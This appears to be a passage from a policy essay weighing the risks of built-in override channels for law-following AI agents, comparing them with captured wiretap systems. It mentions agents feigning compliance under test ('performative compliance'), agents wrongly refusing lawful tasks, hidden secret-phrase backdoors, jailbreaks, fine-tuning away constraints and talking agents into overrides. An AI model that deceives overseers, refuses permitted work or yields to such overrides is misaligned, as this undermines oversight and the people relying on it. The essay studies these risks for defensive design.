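There is some disagreement about how effective controls outside the model can be. Liu and colleagues considered an external access module and expected it to refuse too often, since an answer might mix public and restricted knowledge and the module would have to reject all of it. This objection seems weaker for agents, because a filter can block one attempt to connect to a laptop and let the rest of the task continue.

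Hernandez Delgado doubts that training can make an agent reliably follow the law. An agent might learn to look law-abiding in tests and behave differently once oversight weakens, which she calls "performative compliance". She therefore puts more weight on outside controls and wants developers to monitor agents after deployment and restrict what they can do. If she is right, a switch that turns off the monitoring could be more dangerous than one that turns off the trained refusal, because the monitoring may do more to keep the agent from breaking the law.

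### Extra permissions for vetted accounts

A mild form of this already exists. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company's Daybreak programme began offering two levels of access, Blue and Red, in August 2026 to approved defenders who look for and fix security flaws. The access is for "explicitly authorized engagements". Testing a system with its owner's permission is normally legal, so the access does not suspend the law. The same entry lists a model called gpt-5.6-cyber, so a vetted account can also give access to a separate model.

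The developer would check that a police cybercrime unit is genuine and mark its accounts as allowed to use the agent to enter computers. A detective would log in, type the case number and start the agent. The developer would record which account acted, when, and against which computer. A stolen login would work only through the developer's service, and the developer could close the account within minutes of discovering the theft.

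The main weakness is that the detective holds the permission whether or not she has a warrant. Unless the system requires a court order each time, she can enter a different laptop tomorrow without one. The vetting could also fail, for example if an applicant writes from a stolen government email account bought from criminals.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Where the privilege sits, and who can use it | Record of use | Reach of a stolen copy | Revocation | Kinds of capture it is most exposed to |
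|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated instruction | A signing key; whoever holds it | The signed order, on the server that checked it | Every agent that relies on the key | Cancel the key | Impersonation of a requester; an intruder on the server |
| Secret key in the model | The model and its users' memories or files; anyone who knows the phrase | The request, if somebody stores it | Every copy of that model | Retrain the model and replace every copy | An intruder operating the override; misuse by a holder |
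| Separate model | The model file; anyone who can run it | Perhaps none outside the holder's own systems | Any suitable computer | Impossible once a copy has escaped | Entry through a supplier; misuse by a holder |
| Outside setting | An administrator's account; whoever controls it | A log of changes, unless that is off too | The systems that the account manages | Restore the setting and change the password | An intruder operating the override; entry through a supplier |
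| Vetted account | The developer's account records; whoever can log in | Each request, by account | What that account may do on the developer's service | Close the account | Impersonation of a requester; misuse by a holder |

The entry for a separate model assumes that the police run the model themselves. If the developer ran it on its own servers, this option would be closer to a vetted account.

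The designs that are easiest to audit and revoke rely on a central server, which accumulates sensitive information. If every police force sends its orders to one AI company, the company holds a list of the suspects whose computers the police are entering. A foreign intelligence service would want that list for the same reason that Salt Typhoon wanted the wiretap lists at Verizon and AT&T. Police could keep the list away from the company by running their own unconstrained model, but then nobody outside the police could see how they used it or stop a stolen copy.

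An owner could also combine designs. The agent might enter a laptop only if the request comes from a vetted account and carries an order signed by the court. A thief would then need both a login and a signed order. This would have stopped Lenich, provided the court checked its own signatures. It would be slower in an emergency, and people in a hurry would probably ask for a way around it.

### What developers publish about unlocking rules

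OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and reorganised it around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new edition with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

That order has five levels, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come only from the Spec, and no message can override them. OpenAI can change system rules for a particular product or group of users, but its customers can't. Below that, developers and users can change most of the defaults.

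The 2025 edition includes an example very close to an override channel. A system message, the kind only OpenAI can add, tells the model that it is in a "safety testing mode" and should ignore all safety policies. A user then asks for sexual content about a minor. The model is supposed to refuse, because even a genuine message from OpenAI can't override a root rule.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the top level in its published rules, then called Platform, had the same authority as System until September 2025. OpenAI then renamed it Root and placed it above System.

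The Spec's root rules are mostly prohibitions, and according to the 2025 edition they cover conduct that could violate laws. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 edition emphasizes this more. So if a model followed the Spec perfectly, no message from anyone could make it break a root rule against illegal acts.

However, the police might not need an override. The 2025 edition prohibits high-risk activities such as hacking "unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". A police force that built its own agent on an OpenAI model could write that authorisation into its instructions. The agent would still have to decide whether the warrant made the search legal, and some other root rule might stop it. If it did go ahead, it would be acting within the rule, so nobody would have had to suspend anything. The weak point would then be the agent's ability to recognise a forged warrant.

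Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. Its January 2026 constitution for its AI model, Claude, includes some hard constraints, which are things Claude should never do. One is giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, as Fortune (2026) reported. Most of the document instead sets out considerations for Claude to weigh and the reasons for them, in the hope that Claude will agree. Mowshowitz draws a similar contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

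An attacker needs an override or a failure of training to get past a fixed rule. If the agent refuses based on its own judgement, a convincing false story might be enough, and there may be no key to steal or revoke. But an agent with good judgement could also refuse a validly signed order that makes no sense, such as a warrant to access every laptop in a newspaper's office.

### Published rules and overrides that exist in practice

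These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. A model may therefore break a root rule without any override, because its training didn't work well enough.

A rule about messages also excludes only overrides that arrive as messages. In principle, OpenAI's root level excludes both an authenticated instruction and a secret phrase, since the phrase is just more text in the conversation. It doesn't prevent a company from keeping a separate model for internal use or changing the filters around a public one. The company can also rewrite the rules. If OpenAI changed its root policies to make an exception for police with a warrant, models trained on the new version could enter the laptop and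 comply fully with the Spec.

Outsiders also can't confirm from a rulebook that a model contains no secret key. In the SudoLM experiments, the models scored almost the same on general tests with and without the key. The Llama 3 version got 63.9% on a broad test of knowledge both times. A tester who didn't know the key would mostly have seen a model that refused restricted questions as it should. An inspector looking for a hidden override in a police agent would probably need access to the training data and the people who trained the model, as well as to the finished model.

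## Whether the wiretap record carries over to AI agents

Premise 5 of the argument against override channels is that they resemble wiretap channels in the relevant respects, meaning those that help explain why intruders captured the wiretap channels or why the captures did harm. The comparison is a fairly good guide to why somebody would capture an override, because the same spies would want it and its owner might protect it just as poorly. It is a much worse guide to how much harm a capture would do, because that depends on what the agent can do and how the owner builds the override.

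### What the two kinds of channel share

A foreign intelligence service would value access to both wiretap systems and AI override channels. Salt Typhoon's hackers reportedly entered the wiretap systems to learn how much the FBI knew about Chinese spies. An override for agents that carry out military cyber operations would presumably interest the same hackers even more. This applies only to agents with important work, since few spies would spend months on an override for an agent that handles a town's parking fines.

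Secrecy limits inspection of both wiretap systems and AI overrides. Sherr and colleagues could not test a real wiretap system, and an override for police or soldiers would probably be at least as secret. If it ran on a classified network, very few outside experts could look for faults in it.

Carriers had little reason to pay for secure wiretap systems, and an AI company might have little reason to pay for a secure override if a government forced it to build one. But the comparison is weaker because few people choose a phone company for how well it protects the list of FBI wiretap targets, whereas a company that sells agents to governments needs its customers to believe that strangers can't take the agents over. A company that wanted the override for its own purposes, such as correcting mistaken refusals, would have a further reason to protect it.

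Legitimate use of both kinds of channel is also rare compared with ordinary activity. A carrier handles a huge number of calls for each one it copies to the police, and an agent might do thousands of tasks for each one that needs an override, so engineers may pay the function little attention. Rare use could also be an advantage, since a supervisor can examine ten overrides a month far more carefully than ten thousand. Vodafone had no lawful taps to supervise, so any tap was unauthorized, but it did not use this advantage.

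Someone could reply that phone companies never tried very hard, and that engineers would build a much safer override if a regulator insisted. In the podcast discussion *Susan Landau and Alan Rozenshtein Debate End-to-End Encryption (Again!)* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein made a similar point about access to encrypted data. He said that industry often claims it can't meet a proposed limit on car emissions, but engineers meet it once regulators impose it. Landau answered that nobody yet knows how to build secure complex systems, and that companies don't pay to fix the flaws people find unless the fines are high enough.

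Landau's answer is better because cutting emissions does not involve an opponent who studies each new filter and finds a way around it.

### Galligan's argument about a special version of Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes" on classified networks. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said both were already illegal and against its policy, so the contract didn't need to mention them. It threatened to end the contract, label Anthropic a supply chain risk and invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence.

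In *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through*, the technology entrepreneur Matt Galligan compared the Pentagon's demand to a request for an encryption backdoor. He argued that if Anthropic made a version of Claude that could do the forbidden things, even for one department, others could replicate it, steal it or demand it too. Such an exception might be a specially trained model, a switch that changes what the model refuses, a configuration that bypasses its guardrails or a form of access that skips the logs. He also expected every adversary to want a less restricted version of such a capable model.

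The wiretap record supports his point about theft. His point about replication applies much more to a model file than to a setting on the developer's own servers. The FCC's extension of CALEA from phone companies to broadband providers gives some support to his point about demands. A developer that has made one exception can no longer tell the next government that exceptions are impossible.

Galligan treats the lesson from encryption as settled and gives no example of anyone capturing an exception in an AI model. In the dispute, the Pentagon was also asking for lawful uses, which is slightly different from asking for an override for illegal acts. If the Pentagon was right that both disputed uses were illegal, a law-following agent would have refused them without any contract clause. Galligan answers that "lawful" is often only an assertion, because governments act on legal theories that courts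 later reject. This is a good reason to worry about who tells the agent what the law is.

Galligan accepts that the comparison with encryption is imperfect. Somebody either has an encryption key or doesn't, whereas people can talk a model out of its constraints or train them away. He thinks this difference makes exceptions more dangerous, because every government and agency will ask for its own. He may be right about the requests, but technically the difference makes an exception less dangerous. If determined attackers can already get round a model's constraints, an official exception adds less to what they can do.

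### What a thief could do with an override

A captured wiretap yields information, while a captured override lets an intruder make an agent act, which mostly points towards greater harm. A spy who taps a general's phone may learn when fuel deliveries are due, but a spy who controls the general's AI agents might be able to cancel the deliveries. The law also offers less protection after a capture. At the workshop that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, few participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human officials.

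Actions are usually easier to notice than copying, which suggests that captures of AI agents would be shorter. Somebody will notice the missing fuel within a day or two, while Salt Typhoon had access to one carrier's wiretap system for about 18 months. But the harm may be done in less than a day. When hackers robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, they emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, as Constantin reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). Binance and its partners froze or intercepted nearly half of the stolen $6.3 billion within days, but nobody could reverse an assassination. A patient thief could also have the agent only copy files, which might be as hard to notice as a wiretap.

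Only a few companies make the leading AI models, while about 3,000 American carriers have to file wiretap security plans. A few large companies can hire better security staff than a rural carrier can, and a regulator can realistically inspect them all, which points towards fewer thefts. But a theft from one company could reach many government agencies at once, whereas a hacker who has broken into Verizon still has to break into T-Mobile separately. The advantage would also shrink if thousands of police forces could each request an override, because a criminal would need to deceive or rob only one.

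An owner can cancel a stolen key or close a stolen account, but the FBI can't take back a stolen target list. This suggests that stealing a key or account would do less harm, at least once somebody has discovered the theft. A copied model is more like the list because the owner can't take it back, though it loses value as better models appear, much as a list does when investigations end. Premise 5 is therefore stronger for an agency that keeps an unconstrained model than for one that uses signed orders.

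Unlike a phone exchange, an agent might also question a suspicious order. Suppose a warrant names a suspected drug dealer, but the laptop at the address listed belongs to the leader of the opposition. A capable agent could notice the mismatch and ask the judge about it. A complete override would remove this protection, since its purpose is to stop the agent from objecting. A narrower override could suspend only the rule against breaking into computers and leave the agent free to ask whose computer it is.

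The same flexibility creates a weakness, because a hacker might persuade an agent that an emergency justifies an override, whereas no such argument can get a phone exchange to allow a tap.

### If the thief could retrain the model anyway

A spy who steals the weights of a law-following model could train the copy to stop refusing, whether or not the developer had built an override. Galligan concedes that constraints can be "fine-tuned around". If such fine-tuning works reliably, an override adds very little risk once the weights are stolen.

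To illustrate how strong the objection is with invented numbers, we can assume a 5% chance that somebody steals the weights within ten years, and a 90% chance that retraining then works.

- Without an override, the chance that a thief ends up with an unconstrained model is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%.
- With a secret phrase that the thief also knows, it is 5%.

The override adds only half a percentage point. But suppose there is also an 8% chance that somebody captures the override without stealing the weights, for example by taking over an administrator's account. The override adds nearly all of that 8%, because this thief has no weights to retrain. The objection is much stronger for a model whose weights anyone can download.

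A retrained copy is also less useful than the original deployed agent, because it runs on the thief's computers without the logins, files and equipment that a government has given its own agents. Someone who wants to turn a military's agents against it has to control those agents or replace them, and an override would be a direct way to control them.

The objection is weakest against an insider. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a president who orders an assassination already has access to the agents. She would need engineers to retrain them, and any of those engineers might refuse or call a journalist. With an override, she might need only a phrase. Retraining would be easier for a government that trained its own models and chose its engineers for their loyalty.

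### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

Most of the wiretap record comes from years when neither hackers nor defenders had capable AI, so past capture rates may no longer apply. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports an August letter in which more than 100 companies said that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The letter is a forecast, and some of those companies sell AI, so it can't be used to estimate a new rate.

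The Binance theft shows in more detail what may be changing. According to Constantin and to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, it went as follows:

- **June 2026:** An engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets downloads a tampered version of a programming tool. Binance notices, replaces his computer and resets his credentials, but the hackers have already learned who his colleagues are.
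- **September:** Someone posing as a project director at a fake company interviews a second engineer for a job. The engineer downloads a coding test that contains malicious software.
- **20 October:** The hackers use his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** With stolen credentials, they run a script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets.

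The FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, as Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea denies it.

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, who runs a security company. He thinks the hack was new because the victim had AI, and he says none of the other steps required a model. An organisation that gives its agents wide permissions may be giving the same permissions to whoever takes over an employee's laptop.

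The published accounts don't explain what the AI tool did on 20 October or whether the hackers could have managed without it. They also don't mention anyone suspending the tool's constraints, so this was not a captured override. A single theft, however large, can't show that captures have become more frequent.

The signing service is a closer parallel to an override. *Security Incident Update*, Binance's first statement after the theft, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. It said the hackers had instead submitted unauthorised withdrawals through a service they had broken into. If that early finding was right, they didn't need to steal the keys, because they could get Binance's own system to approve the withdrawals. In the same way, a court could store its key for signing overrides securely and still lose control of it if an intruder took over the computer that sends orders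 to be signed.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography behind signed orders

A signed override order is safe only if nobody can work out the court's secret key from the public key that servers use to check its signatures.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using its Claude Mythos Preview model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the Cryptography Engineering blog, the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. It recovers keys and lets the attacker sign any message. The finding did not affect any system in use.

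An attack like this on a scheme that courts did use would let a forger sign a warrant for any laptop in the country without access to the court's vault. Cancelling the key wouldn't help for long, because the forger could work out its replacement too. The court's logs would show nothing unusual, because its system wouldn't have made the signature. An auditor could still find the forgery by comparing the orders that agents received with those the court had issued.

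In the next announcement, a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptography in use on the internet. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there from the start. The companies named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret.

It's therefore unclear whether anyone could use the weaknesses to forge a signature. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the companies' statement leaves open whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. US government notices issued three days earlier were hard to reconcile. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three agencies, including the NSA,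 reported no immediate and widespread threat.

The companies said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and that both companies would move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027. Someone designing an override now could use the new standards from the start. HAWK's fate shows that a new scheme isn't necessarily safe, although HAWK was only a candidate, not one of the standards the companies call unaffected.

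No known capture of a wiretap channel involved breaking the mathematics behind its cryptography. The intruders in Athens rewrote software, Salt Typhoon used known flaws and weak accounts, and Lenich forged judges' signatures. The new findings may give attackers another route, which is a reason to raise any rate based on the old cases, though by how much is a guess. The companies point out that testing finds weaknesses early enough for defenders to act, so the rate might fall again once owners have replaced the old schemes.

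### What it costs to have no override

Without an override, an agent that is wrong about the law will sometimes refuse to do something lawful and important. Galligan calls this a reliability failure and accepts that it's a legitimate concern for the military. The harm depends on how often it happens and on whether a human can take over in time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency gives its agents 10,000 sensitive tasks a year and they wrongly refuse 2% of them, or 200. If human staff can take over in time in 95% of those cases, the agency loses 10 tasks a year. If the agents' legal judgement improves and they wrongly refuse only 0.1%, it loses one task every two years, though that task could still be a soldier's call for help.

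Agents' legal judgement seems to be improving quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades about three years later. Exams are an imperfect test because they don't require students to judge whether the documents in front of them are genuine. Galligan also cites Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who said that Anthropic's safeguards on classified networks had "never been triggered". This suggests that the safeguards had caused little trouble, but they covered far less than all of the law.

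Galligan suggests an arrangement that would reduce the drawback further. The agent would do the planning and analysis, and a human would have to approve any surveillance or use of force. Police could go beyond approval and have an officer carry out the disputed act. If an agent refused to enter a suspect's laptop despite a valid warrant, it could still prepare the paperwork and analyse the files once an officer had copied them.

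### Lawful hacking as a precedent

Police have no built-in channel into encrypted phones, so they rely on lawful hacking, which exploits flaws that already exist in a device. Rozenshtein told the podcast that he stopped doubting this approach mainly because he had heard little about the issue for about five years, although Apple kept improving the iPhone's security. He inferred that the FBI could buy good enough hacking tools. The breach of the CALEA systems then reminded him how badly a built-in channel could go wrong.

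The FBI's silence has another possible explanation. Landau pointed out that in 2019 she had joined a group of experts who agreed that no law should require access until technology existed that could provide it safely. Two members, Avril Haines and Lisa Monaco, later took senior government posts, which Landau thinks partly explains the silence. If she is right, the silence is weaker evidence of how well lawful hacking works. Rozenshtein says his view is open to revision and expects another terrorist attack to reopen the argument.

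The precedent also applies unevenly across agencies. Landau said that New York or Chicago can run a forensic laboratory but that smaller cities need outside help with training and tools. A small police force whose AI agent refused a lawful task might likewise have nobody able to do it by hand.

Copying lawful hacking itself for AI agents would be risky. It would mean finding a jailbreak, which is wording that gets past an agent's refusal. Breaking into a phone can be expensive, which discourages police from doing it casually. Rozenshtein recalled testimony by the FBI's director that the tool for the San Bernardino terrorist's iPhone had cost several times the director's salary. A jailbreak, though, may be a paragraph of text that anyone can copy for free. An agency that relied on one would also have a reason not to tell the developer about it.
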